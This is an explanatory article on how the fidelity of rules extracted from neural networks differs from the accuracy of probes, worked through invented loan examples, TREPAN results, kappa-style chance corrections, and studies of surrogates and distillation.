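# Fidelity of extracted rules and accuracy of probes: what each score shows about a neural network

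## Two kinds of score and what each is measured against

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers set during training rather than from rules that a programmer wrote down. Its developers can look up every one of those numbers, but the numbers don't explain what the network does or why. Researchers often fit something simpler to the network and study that instead. Some fit a readable model, such as a short list of if-then rules, that imitates the network's outputs. Its score, called fidelity, measures how closely its outputs match the network's. Others train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover some property of the input from the numbers that the network computes along the way. Its score, called accuracy, measures how often it identifies that property correctly. Both scores are usually percentages and both rise as the fit improves, so they are easy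 to mistake for two versions of one measurement.

### Networks, surrogates and probes

The feedforward network is the simplest kind to describe, and *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) gives the standard description. An input layer receives the features of a case, such as a loan applicant's income and age. Each unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed function to the result. The resulting numbers, called the layer's activations, are the inputs to the layer after it. The last layer gives the output, which is a number in some tasks and a category in others. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples. Larger networks, including the language models behind chatbots, have more elaborate layers, but the same terms apply. A language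 model's output is text, produced one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to reproduce a trained network's outputs from the same inputs. To make one, you run the network on many inputs, record its outputs, and fit the simpler model to them instead of to the true answers. Surrogates in a readable form are called extracted rules. They may be a set of if-then rules, a decision tree, or an automaton, which is a diagram of states and the moves between them. Some extraction methods use the network's internals. El Mekkaoui and colleagues call a method decompositional if it derives a rule for each hidden unit and then combines those rules, and pedagogical if it treats the network as a black box. Both kinds of method produce rules that take an input and return an output, so the same scores apply to both.

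A probe predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, distinguishes two datasets. The network is trained on the first for its own task, such as labelling texts as positive or negative. The second has different labels, such as the part of speech of each word. The researcher passes the second dataset through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to predict the new labels from them, without changing the network's weights. The simplest probe is linear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, describes it as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, which a fixed function turns into a prediction. If the probe predicts the labels well on inputs that were not used to train it, a probe of that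 kind can decode the property from that layer.

### Two choices behind every score

Computing such a score involves two choices. The fitted model can take in either the network's inputs or its activations. Researchers can then compare the model's predictions with the network's own outputs or with external labels, which are values that people, a dataset or another program assigned without using the network. The two choices are independent, so there are four possible scores.

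In this section, *x* is an input, *f(x)* is the network's output, *a(x)* is its activations at a chosen layer, *y(x)* is the correct answer for the network's task, and *z(x)* is the external label for the property a probe is trained to predict. A surrogate is written *s* and a probe *p*. Each score is the share of test inputs that satisfy an equation.

| The fitted model takes in | Reference: the network's outputs | Reference: external labels |
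|---|---|---|
| the inputs | fidelity: *s(x) = f(x)* | rule accuracy: *s(x) = y(x)* |
| the activations | accuracy of a probe for the network's own output: *p(a(x)) = f(x)* | probe accuracy: *p(a(x)) = z(x)* |

The definitions in the top row match those in Zhou's *Rule Extraction* (2004), which gives fidelity as one minus the probability that the rules and the network disagree, and accuracy as one minus the probability that the rules and the desired function disagree. Comparing outputs in this way is common; *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, lists 34 references under this measure. Fidelity is also practical to measure because it requires the network's predictions but no access to its internals, as Burger (2026) notes in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*. Because it compares the rules only with those predictions, fidelity does not measure agreement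 with observed outcomes, and a surrogate can score high by copying the network's mistakes.

The gap between the two scores in that row can be large. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The paper scored it with R², the proportion of the variation in one set of numbers that another set accounts for, where 1 is a perfect match. The same surrogate scored 0.92 against the network's predictions and 0.67 against the actual costs.

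In the bottom row, the right-hand score is the familiar one from the probing literature. The left-hand score has no settled name, though researchers on language models now use it often. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) notes that its probes need no manual labelling because the network's own text supplies the labels. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes probes that take the activations at the end of a prompt, before the network has written any reasoning, and predict its final yes-or-no answer. The target can also be a number. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens long a language model's answer would be. On a set of school mathematics problems, a probe that used only the activations at the end of the prompt missed the length by about 42 tokens on average, while always guessing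 the median length missed by about 59. This score is an average error, so lower is better, but it is still measured against what the network did.

The two scores in the bottom row are easy to confuse when the network is usually right, because its outputs then mostly match the true answers. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes them by training separate probes on the same task. Some probes predict the result that a language model is about to write at each step of a worked solution, and the best of these reach about 92% accuracy. Others predict the correct result. The two targets differ only where the model makes an error, so a mix-up between them would show up only in those cases.

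*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe trained to predict which option a model would choose, but which seems to have picked up something closer to the right answer. (A looped language model runs the same layers several times over.) In one run, about 88% of the answers that the researchers could parse were correct. On 155 wrong answers, the probe picked the correct option 69.7% of the time and the model's own option 17.4% of the time. On pairs of answers to the same question that ended in different options, it matched each answer's own option 54% of the time, which the data cannot distinguish from chance. The sample is small, but the gap between 69.7% and 17.4% is wide, and an overall accuracy figure would have hidden it.

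The name a study uses for its method is a poor guide to which of the four scores it computed. It is safer to check what the method took as input and what its output was compared with. For example, *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) uses "surrogate" for rules that take a network's internal quantities as input, and checks those rules against the network's outputs, which puts them in the bottom left of the table.

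### An invented loan network

An invented network has two yes-or-no inputs, high income and age over 40. Each is true for half of all applicants and the two are independent, so applicants fall into four equal groups. The hidden layer has two units, one that copies the income input and one that copies the age input. The output is "approve" when the income unit is on and "refuse" when it is off, and the weight on the age unit is zero. In both age groups, 90% of applicants with a high income repay and 90% of those without one do not.

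The surrogate rule "approve if income is high" gives the same output as the network in all four groups, so its fidelity is 100%. It matches true repayment in 90% of cases, so its rule accuracy is 90%. The network's own accuracy is also 90%, because the rule and the network never disagree. The rule "approve if over 40" agrees with the network only in the two groups where income and age coincide, so its fidelity is 50%. Its accuracy is also 50%, because it is right 90% of the time in those two groups and 10% of the time in the other two.

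A probe trained to predict age from the two hidden activations reaches 100% accuracy by putting all its weight on the age unit, even though age never affects the network's output. Guessing would give 50%. A probe for the network's own output also reaches 100%, by putting its weight on the income unit. A probe for true repayment cannot exceed 90% from the same activations, because nothing in the hidden layer separates the high-income applicants who will repay from those who will default.

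Two changes to the network show what these scores don't measure. The first deletes the age unit, which changes no applicant's outcome. The second keeps both hidden units but rewires the output so that the network approves everyone over 40 and ignores income.

| Network | Fidelity of the income rule | Accuracy of the income rule | Accuracy of the best age probe | Accuracy of the best probe for the network's own output |
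|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| age unit deleted | 100% | 90% | 50% | 100% |
| output follows age | 50% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The income rule has the same fidelity and accuracy in the first two networks, so neither score shows that only one of them carries the applicant's age in its hidden layer. The age probe is 100% accurate in both the first and third networks, although age has no effect on the output in one and determines every decision in the other. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show which applicants get a loan.

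The rule has 100% fidelity across all four combinations of inputs, so it establishes that age makes no difference to the original network's output. It doesn't show whether the hidden layer contains information about age. The rule is more useful than the probe to a regulator who wants to know whether the network treats older applicants differently. An engineer who plans to build a second system on top of the hidden layer, and worries that information about age might leak into that system, needs the probe.

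The third column can also mislead, because the income rule's accuracy stays at 90% even for the network that ignores income. Rule accuracy compares the rule with repayment, and once the rule is written down, the calculation doesn't use the network.

### Where the two traditions come from

Rule extraction is the older practice. Zhou traces it to the end of the 1980s and to Gallant, who built expert systems with a neural network as the knowledge base and extracted if-then rules from a simple network to explain the system's inferences. El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first method to 1988 and found many papers from the 1990s, a decline afterwards, and new interest in recent years. The rules were meant from the start to help explain the network, so it was natural to ask whether they behaved as it did (fidelity), but people also wanted them to be correct (accuracy). A framework that Andrews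 and colleagues published in 1995 asks for both, along with consistency across training runs and comprehensibility. Zhou, writing nine years later, describes it as the prevailing framework. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, reported fidelity and accuracy percentages side by side for the decision trees extracted by their algorithm TREPAN.

Belinkov names two studies from 2015 as perhaps the first to use probing. Both predicted linguistic properties from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language system. Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for image networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points, which take readings without disturbing what they measure. In the image classifier ResNet-50, their probes'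 error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at a late layer. Their labels were the image classes the network had learned to predict, but they noted that any other set of labels would work, and language researchers went on to use others. According to Barez and colleagues, probing research was most active between 2016 and 2019, with studies that looked for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length in a layer's activations.

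Researchers who used probes wanted to know what a representation contains, so they checked the probe's predictions against an annotated dataset. The resulting score doesn't take the network's own task into account. Belinkov writes that by the time the probe has its result, "we have forgotten about the original task". Black-box fidelity compares the outputs of the extracted rules with those of the network, without examining the representation. A fidelity of 95% and a probe accuracy of 95% therefore support different claims.

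## How fidelity is measured

The most common formula for fidelity is the one that Zhou gave in 2004:

fidelity = 1 − P(*s(x)* ≠ *f(x)*),

where *s(x)* is the surrogate's output, *f(x)* is the network's, and P is the probability of a disagreement on an input picked at random from the test set. Recent papers still use it. *RCProb* (2026), a method for turning ensembles of decision trees into rules, counts the share of test cases on which rules and ensemble make the same "hard" prediction, meaning the same class regardless of how confident either model is. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, use the same definition for rules that imitate language models trained to sort texts into categories.

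The formula does not define what counts as a good score. A surrogate can agree with a network quite often without imitating it in any meaningful sense, and it can score well on one set of inputs and badly on another.

### When the outputs are numbers

A count of matching classes ignores how close the outputs were. Suppose a loan network outputs a probability of repayment and approves anyone above 0.5. If the network gives an applicant 0.51 and the surrogate gives 0.49, the count treats this as a complete miss. If the network gives 0.99 and the surrogate 0.51, it treats this as a perfect match. For outputs like these it makes more sense to average the squared difference over the test inputs:

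D = average of (*s(x)* − *f(x)*)²

Lower is better, and 0 means the two models always give the same number. Burger calls this quantity the fidelity loss and gives a reason for squaring when the outputs are probabilities. Suppose the network's probabilities are exactly right, so that an applicant with *f(x)* = 0.7 repays with probability 0.7. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast error, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default). The surrogate's expected Brier score is then worse than the network's by exactly (*s(x)* − *f(x)*)², so D is the average increase in expected Brier score from using the surrogate in place of the network. Real networks are rarely exactly right, and D doesn't measure how far off they are.

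D also depends on the units of the output, which makes it hard to compare across tasks. Eshbaugh gets around this by dividing by the variance of the network's outputs:

R² = 1 − D / Var(*f*)

A surrogate that always gave the network's average output would score 0, and a worse one would score below 0. The insurance surrogate's score of 0.92 therefore means that D was 8% of the variance in the network's predictions. Eshbaugh also tested the score on a case where a linear surrogate ought to fail, using a network trained on noisy samples of the curve *x* sin *x* between −4 and 4. The network learned the curve well (R² of 0.98 against the data), but the linear surrogate scored −0.01 against the network. The curve is symmetric about zero, so any slope that improves the line's fit on one side worsens it on the other.

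Fidelity can be measured in many other ways. An online catalogue of evaluation measures from the German research centre DFKI includes Pearson correlation and KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. These measures aren't interchangeable. A surrogate that always output half the network's probability would correlate with it perfectly, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it would never approve a loan.

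### How TREPAN builds a tree

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1995, uses fidelity both to build a decision tree and to score the result. An ordinary decision-tree program learns from a fixed set of examples. Every split divides those examples into smaller groups, so the choices near the bottom of the tree are based on very little data. TREPAN avoids this problem by using the network as an oracle, a source that will classify any input given to it.

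1. The network classifies its own training examples, and TREPAN uses those answers in place of the true labels. The tree starts as a single leaf.
2. For each leaf *n*, TREPAN computes reach(*n*) × (1 − fidelity(*n*)). Reach is the estimated fraction of inputs that end up at the leaf, and fidelity(*n*) is the tree's estimated fidelity on those inputs. TREPAN expands the leaf with the largest product.
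3. Before it splits a leaf, TREPAN collects a minimum number of cases there, 1,000 in the 1995 experiments. If too few training examples reach the leaf, it makes up more. It draws a value for each feature from a distribution fitted to the training data, keeps to the conditions set higher up the tree, and has the network classify the result.
4. TREPAN finds the best test on a single feature and then tries to improve it by adding conditions. The result is an *m*-of-*n* test, which an input passes if at least *m* of the *n* conditions hold.
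5. A leaf stays a leaf if TREPAN can be confident that the network puts nearly all the inputs there in one class. The whole tree stops growing at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes, enough for four full levels of tests.

The product in step 2 is the leaf's contribution to the tree's total disagreement with the network. A leaf that 40% of inputs reach, with a local fidelity of 90%, contributes 0.04. A leaf that only 10% reach, with a local fidelity of 50%, contributes 0.05, so TREPAN expands that one first. The products for all the leaves add up to one minus the fidelity of the whole tree. TREPAN doesn't use the true labels to choose a leaf, so copying the network's wrong predictions counts as much as copying its correct ones.

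The *m*-of-*n* tests keep the trees small. A lender's rule might require at least two of high income, no missed payments, and five years in the same job. A tree that tested one feature at a time would need several nodes to express this rule. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that develops the algorithm further, Craven (1996) explains that the design rests on the assumption that many networks have no description that is both short and perfectly faithful. Any loss of fidelity should fall on inputs that rarely occur, so TREPAN models the distribution of the training data when it generates queries.

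Craven and Shavlik used held-out real examples for the final scoring, although TREPAN could have generated any number of artificial inputs for this step too. Craven's reasons are that the algorithm hasn't used these examples, so the estimate is unbiased, and that they come up about as often as they would in practice.

Craven and Shavlik tested the method on four datasets. The networks had to diagnose heart disease in 303 patients, recognise promoters (stretches of DNA where copying of a gene begins) among 468 sequences, find protein-coding regions in 20,000 DNA sequences, and identify the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes.

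| Dataset | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On all four problems, the extracted trees were more accurate than trees that the standard program C4.5 learned directly from the data. For heart disease, the extracted trees were 81.8% accurate and the C4.5 trees 71.0%. Craven and Shavlik concluded from the last column that the extracted trees closely approximate their networks.

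### How much of the agreement comes from accuracy

Two models that are usually right will usually agree, whether or not one was fitted to the other. Craven and Shavlik didn't report how much agreement to expect from accuracy alone, but we can calculate it from their table with simple arithmetic because all four tasks have only two classes, as Craven's thesis confirms.

If the tree's errors on the promoter sequences were independent of the network's, both models would be right on 0.906 × 0.876 = 79.4% of sequences and both wrong on 0.094 × 0.124 = 1.2%. Because there are only two classes, the models give the same answer when both are wrong, so they would agree on 80.5% of sequences. The observed fidelity was 85.7%, which is 5.2 percentage points above the expected level, or about 0.27 of the possible excess of 19.5 points. For heart disease, the same calculation gives an expected agreement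 of 71.9%, and the observed excess is about 0.79 of the possible excess.

The table also contains enough information to work out how many of the network's errors the tree reproduces. With two classes, exactly one of the models is right whenever they disagree. Write *d* for the share of disagreements, *u* for the share of inputs on which only the tree is right, and *v* for the share on which only the network is right. Then

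*u* + *v* = *d*, and *v* − *u* = network accuracy − tree accuracy.

For the promoters, *d* is 14.3% and the accuracies differ by 3.0 points, so *u* is (14.3 − 3.0) / 2 = 5.65%. The network is wrong on 9.4% of sequences. The tree is right on 5.65 of those 9.4 percentage points and repeats the network's mistake on the other 3.75, which is about 40% of the network's errors. For heart disease, the tree repeats about 90% of the network's errors.

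| Dataset | Agreement expected from accuracy alone | Observed fidelity | Share of the possible excess | Share of the network's errors that the tree repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart disease | 71.9% | 94.1% | 0.79 | 90% |
| promoters | 80.5% | 85.7% | 0.27 | 40% |
| protein coding | 86.5% | 92.4% | 0.44 | 58% |
| voting | 84.4% | 95.9% | 0.74 | 83% |

The heart-disease and protein-coding trees have nearly the same fidelity, 94.1% and 92.4%, but the heart-disease tree repeats nine in ten of its network's errors, while the protein-coding tree repeats fewer than six in ten. Raw fidelity does not show this difference because high accuracy in both models inflates the score. Most test inputs are then easy cases that any competent model would get right, so agreement on them gives little information about the particular network.

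The promoter networks made about 44 errors on the 468 sequences. The trees repeated about 18 of them, classified the other 26 or so correctly, and made about 40 errors that the networks did not. Each correction raises a tree's accuracy but lowers its fidelity. With so few errors, the 40% could easily be off by ten points, but it is unlikely to be off by enough to close the gap with heart disease.

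Craven's later results show that a few points of fidelity can matter a lot. In his thesis, he allowed TREPAN up to 31 internal nodes and required 10,000 cases for each decision. For promoters, fidelity rose from 85.7% to 89.1%, while the trees' accuracy stayed about the same at 87.4%. By the same arithmetic, the share of network errors that the trees repeat rose from 40% to 59%. The trees also became much harder to read, averaging about 106 feature references, up from 24.

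The thesis also covers diagnosing faults in telephone lines, a task on which the networks were much less accurate. An ensemble of twenty networks was right 65.3% of the time and the extracted tree 63.3% of the time. The tree's fidelity was 89.3%, almost identical to the 89.1% for promoters. But if the tree's errors were unrelated to the networks' errors, the two would agree at most 54% of the time on the telephone task, compared with 80% for promoters. The 54% is a maximum because the telephone task has three classes, so two wrong answers can differ. The telephone tree therefore achieved at least 0.77 of the possible agreement above these levels, and the promoter tree only 0.44.

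Gao and colleagues directly measured how often rules repeat a classifier's errors. Their rules use up to 16 yes-or-no variables, each named after a word, which the method reads from the classifier's activations rather than from the text itself. Across six two-class tasks, the rules matched the classifier on 88.8% of test texts on average. On the 281 texts that the classifier got wrong, they matched it 66.2% of the time. A rule that always gave the correct answer would have matched it on none of those texts, so the rules captured something about the classifier's mistakes. Rules of the same size built on the literal words of the text matched it on 50.9% of them.

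Gao and colleagues then refitted the rules to the true labels, using the same variables. Fidelity hardly changed, at 88.7%, and the rules still matched the classifier on 63.7% of its errors. This is probably because the variables reflected some of the classifier's mistakes. The method had taken the variables from the classifier's activations and chosen them for their association with its predictions.

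### Correcting for chance

The "share of the possible excess" is an instance of a standard statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two models agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as two independent models would. The usual version compares the labels that the models output. The other version, called error consistency, compares only whether each model was right or wrong on each input. Geirhos and colleagues proposed it in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) to compare image classifiers with people, and others have since adapted it to language models. The calculation on the TREPAN table gives error consistency.

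Kappa on labels corrects for lopsided outputs. If a network refuses 95% of applicants, the rule "refuse everyone" has a fidelity of 95%, but the agreement expected by chance is also 95%, so its kappa is 0. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), two automatic classifiers labeled a language model's written reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. On one group of 3,232 cases they agreed 82.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.35. On another group they agreed less often, 80.8% of the time, but kappa was higher, at 0.42. Some researchers on surrogates now build this correction into their standards. Biloš and colleagues, for example, count a rule as faithful only if the average kappa between its labels and the network's is at least 0.8.

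Kappa on labels and error consistency can differ a lot. If the promoter network and its tree each called half of the sequences promoters, the expected agreement on labels would be 50%, and kappa would be (85.7 − 50) / 50 = 0.71, far above the error consistency of 0.27. Kappa is higher because it compares the tree with a random guesser that calls half of the sequences promoters, while error consistency compares it with an unrelated model of the same accuracy. Error consistency is the more demanding test if the purpose of extracting rules is to learn about a particular network rather than its task, but it requires the true answers, which kappa on labels does not.

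*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa using a case in which one model copies the other's response with some probability and otherwise answers independently. If both models give each response at the same rate, kappa equals the probability of copying. If their rates differ, kappa equals that probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch. For the promoters, the formula implies that the tree copies the network's success or failure on about 30% of sequences. The tree repeats 40% of the network's errors, so the other 10 percentage points would be coincidence. For heart disease, the copying rate is about 85%.

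Error consistency has its own problem when the network is almost perfectly accurate. It measures whether the surrogate's errors coincide with the network's, so if the network makes no errors, a surrogate that makes a few scores 0, even if it matches the network on 99% of inputs. The score is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval still spanned about 0.2 with 400 test cases. The difference between heart disease (0.79) and promoters (0.27) is well outside that range, but the difference between heart disease and voting (0.74) could be noise.

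A simpler precaution is to report a baseline next to the score. Gao and colleagues use a rule that always gives the most common answer, which matches between 50.0% and 57.2% of the classifier's outputs on their two-class tasks. Another option is to measure agreement separately on the inputs the network accepts and those it rejects, then weight the two groups equally. Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) needed something like this in *AtomEx* because they explain one class at a time from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. A rule that labeled every picture "not a school bus" would agree with the network on about 99.9% of a random sample, but would score 50% with equal weighting.

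Their explanations reached about 99% on this balanced score, but most of the rejected pictures in the test set looked nothing like the class in question. When Tredowicz and colleagues restricted the rejected pictures to the five classes that the network treats as most similar, fidelity fell to 67% for beagles and 85% for school buses. Balancing had corrected for the rarity of school buses, but it hadn't made the other pictures harder to tell apart from them.

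### Which inputs the average covers

A fidelity score is an average over some population of inputs, called the evaluation distribution. Burger's study examines how much the choice of distribution matters for local surrogates, which imitate a model only near one input, for example to explain a single loan decision. LIME, a widely used method of this kind, generates variations of the input, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs.

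Burger's first experiment used a small neural network trained to separate two classes in an artificial task with two input features. Burger picked 50 points where the network was nearly undecided, giving each class a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. For each point, Burger fitted a logistic surrogate (a weighted sum that a fixed function turns into a probability) to 3,000 copies of the point shifted by random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, then scored it on another 4,500.

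| Distance from the explained input | Share of test points | Fidelity loss | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 and over | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The surrogates did worst close to the inputs they were supposed to explain, where their loss of 0.1094 corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.33 between the two probabilities. The loss for the whole neighbourhood is only half as large because it is a weighted average of the three regions, and fewer than one test point in twenty fell in the innermost one. As Burger points out, the overall score is accurate for the distribution it was measured on. It does not show how well a surrogate fits the network immediately around the explained input. The inner loss was almost the same whether the surrogates were fitted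 to the network's yes-or-no decisions (0.1094) or to its probabilities (0.1093).

The last column is Burger's measure of how much better the surrogate does than a stated alternative. For a reference predictor *r*,

Target-Model Skill = 1 − D(*s*, *f*) / D(*r*, *f*),

where each D is the fidelity loss against the network on the same inputs. A score of 1 means an exact match, and 0 means that the surrogate is no better than the reference. Burger's reference was a constant, the network's average probability over the points used for fitting. If the constant were instead the average over the test points, Target-Model Skill would be the same as R². Kappa has this form too, since it equals one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. All of these scores compare the surrogate with something that doesn't imitate the network case by case, and they're only as demanding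 as that comparison. In Burger's experiment even a constant was hard to beat near the explained inputs, where the surrogates removed only about a quarter of its error.

The test points can also be inputs that could never occur. Burger checked this on US census records with five numerical features, including age, weekly working hours, capital gains and capital losses. Adding independent Gaussian noise to each feature produced records that broke a physical constraint 72.86% of the time, mostly because capital gains or losses became negative, which the dataset doesn't allow. Many people have zero for both, and noise makes each value negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three out of four of their noisy records.

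Making the noise follow the correlations in the data didn't help here. Records made that way broke a constraint 73.20% of the time, because correlated Gaussian noise can still turn a zero into a negative value. Correlated noise does help avoid combinations that are possible but very unusual. In a test with two strongly correlated features, it put only 1.2% of points in regions where data are rare, compared with 38.3% for independent noise. Resampling real records from the neighbourhood broke none of the physical constraints. LIME's own sampler broke them in 0.2% of cases in another of Burger's experiments, but that experiment left out capital gains and losses, so the low figure doesn't show that Gaussian noise avoids the problem.

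TREPAN's queries raise a similar concern, because the 1995 version draws each feature's value separately and can produce odd combinations of values. This affects which tree it builds but doesn't distort the reported fidelity, which is measured on real held-out examples.

In a final experiment, Burger kept the test inputs fixed and changed only the fitting data. Each surrogate was a weighted sum of six features, fitted to approximate a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) trained on the census records. Burger fitted surrogates around 250 people and scored them on each person's 50 nearest neighbours among real held-out records. Shuffling the values within columns of the fitting data, which breaks the links between features, changed the feature with the largest weight in 16% to 20% of cases, depending on which columns Burger shuffled. Drawing a new sample changed it in 8%. The average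 fidelity loss stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, so surrogates that disagreed about which feature mattered most were almost equally faithful by this measure.

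## Faithful rules and correct rules

On the promoter sequences, TREPAN's tree repeated only about 40% of its network's errors and got the rest right. Whether that is a fault depends on why someone extracted the tree, and for years the standard criteria for judging extracted rules did not settle the question. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) proposed four criteria: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Consistency means that rules extracted after different training sessions classify the test cases in the same way. Comprehensibility is usually a count of the rules and of the conditions in each one.

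Zhou (2004) accepted each criterion on its own but argued that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. The conflict had appeared in a method that Zhou, Jiang and Chen (2003) developed for extracting rules from ensembles of neural networks. One configuration produced rules that imitated the ensemble well but were only moderately accurate, while another produced rules that imitated it less well but predicted better than the ensemble itself. Requiring both fidelity and accuracy doesn't determine which configuration to prefer.

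### One input on which the network is wrong

Zhou's argument needs only one test case, *t*, on which the network's answer *f(t)* differs from the correct answer *y(t)*. Suppose we can choose the rules' answer *s(t)* without affecting their other answers. It cannot match both *f(t)* and *y(t)*, so choosing *f(t)* gives higher fidelity but lower accuracy than choosing *y(t)*. With three or more classes, *s(t)* can also match neither, which lowers both fidelity and accuracy.

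Suppose a network is right on 90 of 100 test cases. Rules that always copy it have 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy, while rules that are always right have 100% accuracy and 90% fidelity. On each of the network's ten errors, rules can gain a point of fidelity by copying the network or a point of accuracy by being right, but not both. On the other 90 cases, agreeing with the network is the same as being right. Rules that still miss many of those cases can improve on both scores at once, so the trade-off only becomes serious for rules that are already good.

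Research on distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher, gives some idea of how much the conflict matters in practice. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) describes students that identify which jets, or sprays of particles, come from top quarks. In all 30 pairings of teacher and student, the student repeated more of its teacher's false alarms than the same student trained without a teacher. It still performed better overall, because it made far fewer mistakes on the background jets that the teacher had classified correctly. The exception was that students did better without a teacher on the tenth of top-quark jets on which the teacher was least confident. The teacher mistook about half of these for background.

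Greater fidelity can also come with lower accuracy. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier (the student) to imitate another of identical design (the teacher). With few training images, the student was more accurate than the teacher. As they added images, the student agreed with the teacher more often but became less accurate. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, both agreement and accuracy rose as they added images.

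Results for other models are just as mixed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong positive correlation between fidelity and the student's gain when training data are scarce. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) reports no statistically significant link between accuracy and agreement with the teacher when language models solved mathematical problems. A rise in one score is therefore weak evidence of a rise in the other.

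### Replacing the network or understanding it

Zhou chooses the criteria according to what the rules are for. In "rule extraction using neural networks", the goal is an accurate system that people can read, and the network is only a means to it, so Zhou drops fidelity as a criterion. In "rule extraction for neural networks", the goal is to understand the trained network, so Zhou drops accuracy instead. Consistency and comprehensibility matter in both cases. Zhou regards the accurate, readable system as the main goal, arguing that people choose a neural network because it predicts better than the alternatives.

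Extracted rules that are more accurate than the network are useful as a replacement for it but defective as an explanation of it. They can only be more accurate by disagreeing with the network on inputs where it is wrong, and those are often the inputs that someone studying the network most needs to know about. Suppose a lender's network wrongly refuses reliable applicants who have recently changed jobs, and the extracted rules approve them. An auditor who reads the rules will find no sign of the fault, and the network will go on refusing those applicants. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, calls such an outcome "actively bad" for this reason.

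There are even conditions under which a surrogate's departures from the network are sure to improve accuracy. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, were interested in strong language models trained on a weaker model's answers, but their theorem covers any model fitted to another's numerical outputs. It requires the surrogate to be the closest fit to the network within a convex family of functions, meaning one that also contains every weighted average of two members. Linear functions are an example. If the truth also belongs to the family, then

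average of (*s(x)* − *y(x)*)² ≤ average of (*f(x)* − *y(x)*)² − D,

where D is again the fidelity loss. The surrogate therefore improves on the network by at least D. If the truth is a straight line and the network has learned that line plus some wiggles, the best-fitting line removes wiggles and gets closer to the truth. It also hides them from anyone who wants to know what the network learned.

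*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, using KL divergence to measure disagreement. The conditions are hard for extracted rules to meet. Decision trees of limited size don't form a convex family, since averaging two of them can require a larger tree, and researchers can rarely be sure that the truth lies in the family they chose.

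### What fidelity guarantees about accuracy

Although fidelity doesn't measure accuracy, it limits how far the rules' accuracy can be from the network's. If all three scores cover the same inputs,

|rule accuracy − network accuracy| ≤ 1 − fidelity.

When the rules and the network give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so their accuracies can differ only because of the inputs on which they disagree. These inputs are a fraction 1 − fidelity of the total, so the accuracies differ by at most that amount. They differ by exactly that amount when one model is right on all of these inputs and the other is wrong on all of them.

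In TREPAN's heart-disease experiment, the network was 84.5% accurate and the extracted tree's fidelity was 94.1%. The tree disagreed with the network on 5.9% of cases, so its accuracy had to be between 78.6% and 90.4%; it was 81.8%. At 100% fidelity, the tree's accuracy would equal the network's. *NN2Rules* (2022) presents a method that decomposes a network completely into a list of rules, which therefore has exactly the network's accuracy on test data.

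The bound is most useful when labels are scarce. Suppose a supplier reports a network's accuracy on some population, and you can draw unlabelled inputs from the same population. If the rules agree with the network on 98% of those inputs, their accuracy is within about two percentage points of the supplier's figure, apart from sampling error. But the bound covers only average accuracy. With 95% fidelity, all the disagreements could fall on one group that makes up 5% of applicants, and the rules could be wrong about every person in it.

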